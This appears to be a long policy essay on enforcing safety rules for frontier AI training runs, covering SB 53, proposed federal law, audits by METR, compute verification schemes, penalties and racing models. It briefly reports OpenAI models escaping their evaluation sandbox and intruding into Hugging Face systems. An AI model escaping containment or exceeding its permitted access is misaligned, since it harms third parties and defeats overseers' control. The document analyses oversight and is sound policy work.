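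Private evaluators could supply expertise that a government agency lacks, and Anthropic and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors both propose licensing them. The danger is that the government could come to depend on people with reasons to please the companies they evaluate, as the Federal Aviation Administration did with Boeing. The FRONTIER Act would require Congress's auditor to report every year on whether the licensed verifiers were still independent of the AI industry. A yearly report might reveal that they weren't, but probably too late to affect the runs they had already approved.

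Le Pogam shares the worry that such rules would shut out newcomers, though the June thresholds would exempt a company like Larkspur. His charge that companies with large legal teams would write the rules is harder to dismiss. Diario TI reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thinks Anthropic is lobbying for minimal oversight, whatever its essays advocate. It also mentions the draft bill that leaked in October, which would have overridden state laws. In November, Amodei wanted federal law to set minimum requirements that states could add to, and said that obeying it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. He may have changed his mind, or the essay and the draft may reflect different views inside the company. Either way, legislators should judge Anthropic by the text it sends them.

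Freedom Bunker mocks the idea that China would adopt a speed limit too. Amodei replies that American developers have enough of a lead to slow down, and that tighter controls on chip exports and on Chinese access to foreign data centres would protect it. Amodei puts the lead at six to twelve months, though thezvi thinks it is larger. If a 90-day wait delayed American progress by even 30 days, six such waits could reduce that lead by six months. Amodei's reply therefore depends on effective export controls or some agreement with China, as well as on the current lead.

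### One document for the law, another for the company

A developer might comply with any of these laws by writing a document that has little to do with how it makes decisions. thezvi accuses Anthropic of roughly this because it wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. thezvi takes this as proof that Anthropic will make one submission for the law and another "for real".

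SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise only the minimum in their published frameworks, because the frameworks are binding and every ambitious promise in them is a legal risk. A company is safest putting anything stricter in a separate policy that it can change more easily. If a launch is at stake, it can then break the stricter promise and still truthfully report that it complied with its legal framework.

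OpenAI says it keeps its Frontier Governance Framework separate from its Preparedness Framework. The two can define a catastrophe differently, and only the governance framework depends on legal compute thresholds. The governance framework also has a risk category for models that manipulate people on a large scale, which the Preparedness Framework lacks. But its tiers for loss of control, except those for AI self-improvement, are "exploratory" and may change substantially. A rule that applies before a training run would rely on these tiers because they matter most at that stage, but they are the least settled part of the framework.

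A company can have innocent reasons for keeping its legal document separate from its research policy. The legal document needs stable definitions that match the statute, while the research policy should change as the company learns. If every statement in the research policy were enforceable, companies would probably say less in it. Keeping the documents separate may therefore be a reasonable way to get candid research policies, as long as the legal document is strict enough by itself.

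SB 53 also covers some false claims in the second document, the voluntary policy. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company claimed in its policy that it never trained without a certain safeguard, but routinely did, California's attorney general could use that rule. The rule would be much less useful against a company that quietly rewrote the policy before training without the safeguard.

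A legislature could narrow the gap further by requiring the developer to follow the document it files when making decisions. At Larkspur, a regulator would ask for the memo that approved the 1 March run and check which criteria the head of safety had applied. If they differed from the criteria on file, Larkspur would have to explain why and file the criteria it actually uses.

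## How breaches are detected and what they cost

A regulator can ask Larkspur for the memo behind its 1 March run only if it knows the run took place. Suppose the project lead started the run even though the head of safety had never accepted an analysis. The run will finish on 12 April, so anyone who wants to stop it has six weeks to find out, and most ways of finding out take longer.

### Published documents

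Watchdog groups catch companies breaking their safety promises by comparing those promises with what the companies publish about a new model. xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and soon afterwards released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported, based on company documents, that the model violated the policy.

A similar accusation against OpenAI may have been the first test of California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" risk for cybersecurity. Within about a week the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required at that level. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's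 new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which this one couldn't. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

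The Midas Project could act within days because OpenAI had published both the framework and a safety report on the model. Larkspur would publish nothing comparable until it released its model in May, a month after the run ended. If Larkspur kept the model in-house, outsiders might never have anything to compare.

### Incident reports

California requires a large developer to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If Larkspur discovered on 20 March that its model had escaped and injured someone, it would have to tell the state by 4 April, early enough for the state to act on the rest of the run. But a developer that skips the safety analysis for a run has no incident to report if nobody is hurt.

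The Hugging Face breach didn't trigger the reporting duty either. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, not the public. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and shut it down days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests. A victim with weaker security might not have noticed, and nobody outside the companies knows how many escapes have gone unreported.

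### Employees

An engineer at Larkspur could tell the authorities on 1 March, sooner than any other source. She might also know why the project lead went ahead, which a log wouldn't show.

SB 53 specifically protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to each person who reports through it, so someone who reported Larkspur's run on its first day would get one update before the run finished. California's general whistleblower law protects other staff who report lawbreaking, so it would help the engineer if the pre-run requirement were a law, but probably not if it were only a company policy.

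Legal protection may not be enough to get employees to report breaches. Few employees know about any particular run, so the company can often guess who sent an anonymous tip. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face breach. According to thezvi, the stated ground was some form of inappropriate information sharing in an outside safety collaboration. Thezvi takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified but thinks they could discourage others from sharing information. An employee who has seen this happen will want to take the time to be very sure of her facts before she calls the attorney general.

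### Audits, and METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Auditors examine a company on a schedule. METR designed the assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to cover companies rather than single models and to be repeatable whether or not there has been a release. This suits training runs better than a check at release does. But if the audit is in June, it can't reveal what Larkspur did in March until three months later.

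METR's review of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the best example so far of what an auditor can learn. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages and published a redacted version, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

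METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, based partly on benchmark scores. Since October 2025, these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI helping with the research.

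METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), checked Anthropic's August assessment of the risks from automated research against a private version and other internal data. The reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but they found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, they also thought the public report understated how fast research was accelerating.

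METR has also found smaller problems. In May, while reviewing the previous risk report, METR (2026) noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one.

So an auditor with internal data can dispute a company's claim that it is below a threshold, and that claim often determines whether stricter rules apply. But the auditor may be late. METR published its view of the July models on 5 November, 113 days after the date it was judging, which is enough time for Larkspur to complete two six-week runs. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that the review described three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. METR's staff presumably knew about them before the public did.

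Readers also have to take much of the review on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who is now Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, admitted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold research methods, and METR secured the right to disclose that its conclusions depended on evidence it couldn't publish.

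Another restriction is more worrying for a pre-run requirement. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but that Anthropic dropped the check partway through. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But an auditor looking for an undeclared training run would start with the same compute records.

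METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

### How far the companies have kept their promises

An embedded evaluator should detect breaches faster than a periodic auditor because she is already on site. Amodei promised such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" in his September essay, quoted in SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. Altman pledged to match this.

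Anthropic has gone further towards keeping the promise, but its first choice of evaluator was odd. It named the consultancy Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group, and said it would pay for the work itself. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against this kind of commercial tie.

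In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. This arrangement is separate from the eleven-week review and has better terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't block them. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

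OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are narrower. Apollo Research has a team of six for four months, and Transluce, a research group, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run, a smaller job than the one it had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It may, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

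thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For a pre-run requirement this is the biggest gap, since an evaluator could study a training run in great detail without ever asking whether someone had approved it. The three dismissed researchers consider the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and wondering why that was necessary after Altman had promised it publicly. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase, so later ones could be broader. In his commentary on Amodei's November essay, thezvi concludes that neither company has given full employee-like access, partly because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect.

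Some critics doubt that even the better arrangement can work. SE Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at the companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR discloses those ties and says it shares a research centre with some AI company employees. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. But John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

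Krell is probably right about a full audit, but finding a run with no accepted safety case is a much smaller task. The evaluator has to compare a list of all the large runs with a list of all the accepted safety cases. One person could do that every Monday and catch Larkspur within a week. The difficulty is making sure the list of runs is complete.

### Records of compute

Large training runs need thousands of specialised processors for weeks, which makes them hard to hide from whoever owns the hardware. Larkspur's landlord could see that 100,000 accelerators had been busy since 1 March, but couldn't easily tell whether they were training a new model or serving customers with an old one.

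Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to tell in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) His scheme has three parts:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps records of each run, including the data and settings, that are detailed enough to prove how training produced those weights. An inspector can rerun parts of the training to check.
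3. Authorities track the supply of chips, so that nobody can build up a large stock that inspectors don't know about.

If an inspector finds a snapshot that no declared run explains, the developer has trained something in secret. Inspectors only need to check a random sample of chips. If the secret run used a fraction *f* of the chips and the inspector checks *n*, the chance that at least one of them took part is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If Larkspur used its whole cluster, checking any one chip would be enough. If it used only 5%, the inspector would need to check about 60 chips for a 95% chance. At that share, six weeks of work would also take more than two years, so Larkspur would lose the time it hoped to save by rushing.

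That protection is weaker for RL. A company could do a short RL run on relatively few chips, and much of the computation goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks, which looks like ordinary use. Snapshots from different days could still show that the weights had changed, but inspectors would need to take snapshots often, and the developer would have to declare even fairly small runs.

Shavit's scheme would detect a breach at the next inspection, or almost at once if the chips sent their records to a live monitor. However, it depends on chip features and proof methods that weren't ready when he wrote. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues set out six largely independent approaches, including security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and people-based methods such as whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues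 thought governments could eventually combine these approaches to verify compliance, but many of the technologies still had to be built or tested against determined cheats.

Progress in 2026 has mostly been on verifying where chips are. Amodei endorses a Chip Security bill in his November essay, thezvi notes. The version senators introduced in 2025 would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. That would help with the third part of Shavit's scheme, but it wouldn't show how the chips were being used.

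In the meantime, a regulator could start with a less ambitious check, having an evaluator compare the log of a system like OpenAI's Control Room with the data centre's electricity and processor records. The evaluator would have a decent chance of spotting a job that had bypassed the system.

### When a fine is large enough

Even if someone discovers a breach, the likely penalty still has to outweigh the gain, as in the earlier calculation for Larkspur. Comparing actual revenues with actual fines shows how hard that is.

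A developer with revenue of $70 billion a year, close to an unconfirmed press figure for OpenAI in September 2026, takes in about $8.1 billion every six weeks. If waiting six weeks for an analysis would reduce that revenue by 5%, the developer gains about $404 million by not waiting.

SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation. Even if the developer were certain to pay that amount, it would come out $403 million ahead. California would have to prove about 404 separate violations to cancel the gain, though even a fine this small can embarrass a company.

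The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models. That would be $2.1 billion here, enough to deter the developer if the chance of paying is above 19% (404 ÷ 2,100). The Act doesn't punish a developer for starting a run without an accepted analysis, so the calculation only illustrates what a fine of that size could do.

The 5% is a guess, and the answer is very sensitive to it:

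| Share of six weeks' revenue lost by waiting | Gain from not waiting | Chance of a $2.1 billion fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $81 million | 4% |
| 5% | $404 million | 19% |
| 20% | $1.6 billion | 77% |
| 30% | $2.4 billion | Even certainty is not enough |

A 19% chance is harder to reach than it may sound, because the regulator has to discover the breach, decide to pursue it and then win. If it discovers half of all breaches, pursues 60% of those and wins 60% of the cases it pursues, the developer has an 18% chance of paying, just below the 19% needed.

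The AI Act also bases the maximum fine on the previous year's turnover, which favours fast-growing companies. If the developer's revenue has tripled in a year, the maximum is about $700 million, and the chance needed rises to 58%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum for a first offence.

### Other consequences

Unlike a fine, a stop order takes away the time a developer was trying to save. Suppose a developer skips a six-week wait and the regulator then halts its work for twelve weeks. If each week of delay is equally bad for the developer, it gains from breaking the rule only when the chance of being stopped is below one half, whatever its revenue. The regulator therefore doesn't have to estimate the developer's gain and set a fine to match.

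A short order deters developers only if they are almost certain to receive one. The 45-day provisional order in the FRONTIER Act would deter a shortcut that saves six weeks only if the chance of receiving the order was above 93%. If a 90-day final order followed, that threshold would fall to 31%. Under the bill, though, a missing analysis wouldn't be enough to justify either order.

Regulators could also take away the model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, which ran a photo app, delete facial recognition models it had built with its users' pictures. If developers had to delete any model they trained without an accepted safety analysis, they would benefit from the breach only until they were caught, and they would lose the money they spent on the training run. A regulator might hesitate to order a developer to delete a model worth billions, for the reasons Justice Douglas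 gave about the half-built reactor, so the law would have to make deletion the normal result of a breach.

Personal liability gives whoever makes the decision a direct reason to comply. The company pays a fine, while the chief executive may own shares that rise after a successful launch. Since 2002, American law has required the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its financial reports personally, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. An AI developer's chief executive could similarly have to certify every quarter that no large run had started without an accepted analysis, which would be a strong reason to ask for the list of runs. However, frightened managers may put less in writing or arrange for a junior colleague to sign, so the law would have to name the person responsible.

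Civil suits make a developer pay for the harm it causes, which can be far more than a statutory fine. Evidence that the developer broke a safety rule would help the victims' case. But if Larkspur skips its analysis and the run harms nobody, nobody can claim damages. The harm could also exceed what the company can pay. A developer worth $1.5 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage would leave 85% of it uncompensated, and would have no financial reason to worry about that part. Insurance might not cover the rest. According to a lawsuit complaint described in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), Anthropic told regulators in a filing that the whole insurance industry combined might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. thezvi and Amodei both want to keep liability but agree that it can't ensure safety by itself.

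### Courts are slower than training runs

Someone who sues can also ask for an injunction, a court order to stop doing something. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled by 12 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. That was at least 43 days after the request, and Larkspur needs only 42 days for its whole run.

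An earlier case, Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, took longer. Musk sued in August 2024 and in November asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction against OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. The judge refused the injunction 95 days later, but the case continued into 2026. His claims had failed by June 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026).

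In an emergency, a federal court can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, usually for up to 14 days, if the applicant shows that irreparable harm is imminent. Someone outside an AI company will struggle to show that about a training run she can't see and a model that isn't finished. If the law prohibited large training runs without an accepted safety analysis, she would have to prove only that the run had started and that no such analysis existed, which a judge could decide in an afternoon.

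### The cases so far

No court or regulator is publicly known to have stopped a frontier training run. The closest case may be one that Faegre Drinker mentions, a federal suspension of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026, but it concerned access to a model that Anthropic had already trained.

The broadest attempt began on 12 November 2026, when four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want an immediate injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model, Athrappully reports. They are suing under California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies endanger public health and allow their systems to break into other people's computers. They also quote executives' warnings that AI could destroy civilisation.

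To be entitled to sue under that law, private plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property because of the conduct they complain about. The advocacy groups claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. That argument is more promising than it sounds, because in 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss when a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna.

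Persuading a judge to grant the order will be harder. The legislature considered regulating frontier training in 2024 and passed a transparency law a year later, so the companies can argue that a court shouldn't impose a ban that lawmakers didn't. The judge would also need a way to tell whether a new model was "more capable" than the last. A model could be better at programming and worse at everything else, and each side would bring its own benchmarks.

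Other governments have asked for narrower orders. Eight states sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. Hindustan Times reports that, besides financial penalties, they want a court to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. That order would put the burden of proof on OpenAI, as a good pre-run requirement would. But nobody knows how to prove that a model is aligned, so the order would either amount to a ban or leave the judge to decide how much evidence was enough. Florida's request for outside oversight would be easier to enforce, since a judge can check whether an overseer exists and has agreed to the run.

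## How competition changes the incentive to comply

Florida and the eight states want courts to restrain OpenAI, but such orders would not bind its rivals. How much that matters depends on what each developer gains by skipping a safety analysis and on what it expects the others to do.

Suppose Larkspur has one competitor, Marlow, and each has to decide whether to complete the analysis before its next run. The table gives their profits in arbitrary units.

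| | Marlow completes it | Marlow skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Larkspur completes it | 10 each | Larkspur 4, Marlow 14 |
| Larkspur skips it | Larkspur 14, Marlow 4 | 6 each |

If Marlow completes the analysis, Larkspur earns 10 by completing its own and 14 by skipping it. If Marlow skips, Larkspur earns 4 by completing and 6 by skipping. Either way, Larkspur earns more by skipping, and so does Marlow. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both skip and earn 6 each, when they could have earned 10 each if both had completed the analysis.

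An expected penalty (the loss times the chance of suffering it) above 4 on both firms reverses this. With a penalty of 5, skipping the analysis earns 9 if the rival completes it and 1 if the rival skips, so completing it is better in both cases. With a penalty of 3, a firm would still gain by skipping if its rival complied (earning 11 instead of 10), but would lose by skipping if its rival also skipped (earning 3 instead of 4). One firm would therefore probably comply while the other took advantage of it by skipping.

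If the penalty of 5 applies only to Larkspur, Larkspur completes the analysis and Marlow skips it. Larkspur then earns 4 and Marlow earns 14. The law makes Larkspur's run safer but also benefits Marlow, which it doesn't cover.

### When both firms fear the same disaster

The example so far leaves out the danger that the analysis is supposed to prevent. Suppose that one unanalysed run creates a risk of disaster, with an expected loss of 5 to each firm, and that a second such run adds no further risk. Both firms' payoffs are then 5 lower in every outcome where at least one of them skips the analysis.

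If Marlow complies, Larkspur now gets 10 by complying and 9 by skipping. But if Marlow skips, Larkspur gets −1 by complying and 1 by skipping. Each firm wants to do whatever the other does, so the outcome is stable if they both comply or both skip. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each firm mainly needs assurance that the other will comply.

Penalizing one firm can be enough here to make both comply. If Larkspur faces an expected penalty of 3, it complies whatever Marlow does. Marlow knows this, so it complies too, because it gets 10 by complying and 9 by not complying. A rule that binds only one firm is therefore futile only if the other firm cares too little about the disaster.

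It is hard to tell whether the developers are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These answers fit an assurance game, but they also fit a prisoner's dilemma, where firms could honestly say they prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race and still skip the analysis.

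*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to treating the competition to build AGI as a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing raises risks for the racer, that the benefits of winning may be smaller than people think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the table, Marlow's choice doesn't depend on Larkspur's. If Marlow is waiting to see what Larkspur does, Larkspur loses more by skipping the analysis than the table shows.

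### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

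A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* equally careful teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. It stops cutting when the gain and the loss are equal, which gives:

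*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each choosing a safety level from 0 (none) to 1 (total) without knowing its own or its rivals' capabilities. Suppose capability counts twice as much as safety in determining who wins, and each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. In the model, two teams then choose total safety, but five teams choose 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the five teams consider a rival's win only half as bad as a disaster, they choose 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

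Surprisingly, knowing more makes the teams less careful. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In a model of an AI race, a team that knows it is weak skimps on safety to catch up. If every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can choose without being overtaken. For example, if the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1, meaning that teams consider a rival's win as bad as a disaster, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

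These results depend heavily on the assumption that only one team wins. In 2026 several developers earn billions from competing models, and new releases follow quickly, so a developer can easily survive coming second in one round. This assumption would become more realistic if a small lead began to compound, as it might once AI systems do most AI research. The teams in the model also choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other.

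Enmity may fit the industry better than the word suggests, because a developer can have a high *e* just by believing that its rivals would handle powerful AI badly. If every developer thinks it is the responsible one, they all have a reason to cut corners on safety to stay ahead.

*To regulate or not* (2019) adds time to the model of the race. Safe developers spend resources on precautions and move at normal speed, while unsafe ones skip the precautions and move faster, but risk a disaster that hurts only themselves. If the prize is only a few steps away, those who ignore safety tend to win, and regulation can help. But the paper warns against regulating in every case, because when the risk is low, strict rules can slow progress that would benefit society. The assumption that a disaster hurts only the reckless developer fits poorly with the Hugging Face breach, where the first victim was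 another company.

People also seem to race for reasons other than expected profit. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. The unsafe option was faster and had a higher immediate payoff, but it added to a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The experiment and a model built to explain it suggest that unsafe choices come from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as willingness to take risks. A chief executive whose rival has just launched a better model may well feel the same fear, although the participants were playing for an experimenter's money rather than running an AI company.

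### Firms that can watch and respond

Real developers can see some of what their rivals do and adjust. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model this with two firms that develop until they choose to stop for good. Further development raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, neither develops past the point where the risk outweighs the profit from continuing alone.

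In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm continues development if another month would raise its future profits by 3% and carry a 2% chance of destroying the industry. The model includes only the firms' own losses, so even perfect coordination between them could leave everyone else with a risk they would not accept.

The outcome gets worse when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, it can be rational for both firms to race forever, which makes disaster certain. Both firms also race until disaster if each suspects strongly enough that its rival is the kind that never stops. This is a serious problem with more than two firms. If a developer has four rivals and thinks each is 90% likely to stop, independently of the others, the chance that all four stop is only about 66%.

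A second model, from Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, a fraction of the maximum speed of development, and the risk of disaster begins when the leading firm gets ahead of it. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Starting level with each other and with safety research, both firms do better by keeping pace with it than by racing together if:

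risk of disaster per year > (1 − *g*) × (α − β)

Suppose two firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced, and safety research moves at half the maximum speed. Their profits would then grow by 10% a year if both kept pace with safety research, so holding back is better for both once racing carries a risk above roughly 10% a year. But each firm would be tempted to pull ahead if its rival held back. The paper finds that firms always race when the risk is low and can sustain the slower pace when it is high. At intermediate risk, they could do either. Faster safety research makes this restraint easier to sustain, but doesn't by itself rule out a race.

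Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal models, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices. In 2026, developers were also slow to disclose their own restraint. OpenAI announced its October restart three weeks late, and Anthropic disclosed its summer pauses after most of the work had resumed. These disclosures came too late for a rival that might have slowed down in response.

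This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in their model can respond to what they learn only by changing how much they skimp on safety. Real developers have other options, so the newer models fit better on this point. The older result is still a reason to be careful about what developers share. OpenAI published its perplexity scores despite their competitive sensitivity, and a rival that learns from such scores that it is slightly behind may hurry. An evaluator who confirms that a run had an accepted safety case reveals much less about capability and still gives rivals the assurance they need.

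*Racing to Ruin* describes another drawback of transparency. A firm that will learn quickly when its rival stops can wait for the rival to stop first, so faster detection can delay stopping before it helps. The models also assume that firms agree on how dangerous development is. If Marlow puts the risk at a tenth of Larkspur's estimate, it may keep racing regardless of what it knows about Larkspur.

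### How Anthropic's commitment to pause ended

Developers' own policies show how much they were willing to restrict themselves while their rivals remained unrestricted. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't meet the safety requirements for their level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes this commitment as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect, and as one the company was adopting unilaterally.

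Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic would not count other companies' models as part of the existing risk when it assessed how much danger a model added. It wrote in a footnote that other models posing a danger "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to," and that it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom."

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has always included an exception for competition, which *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces through successive versions. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, was much looser. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the American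 government to act.

The main text of the March 2025 version remained strict. Anthropic would restrict deployment and further scaling if it couldn't show that the required safeguards were in place. If temporary measures also failed, it would withdraw a model from use or delete its weights, though it expected such steps to be rare.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. It separates the safety measures Anthropic plans to take whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company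 added that this had not yet happened.

An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Competition wasn't the only reason for the change. In the post announcing it, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that government action had been slow, and that some of the future safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a RAND report that describes the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible". According to Williams and Freund, the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold, because admitting it could force a pause. These are reasonable objections to the old thresholds but weaker reasons for dropping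 the pause, since a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could wait until it can.

Anthropic replaced the pause with promises that depend on its rivals. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in developing such a model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match them, delaying if necessary.

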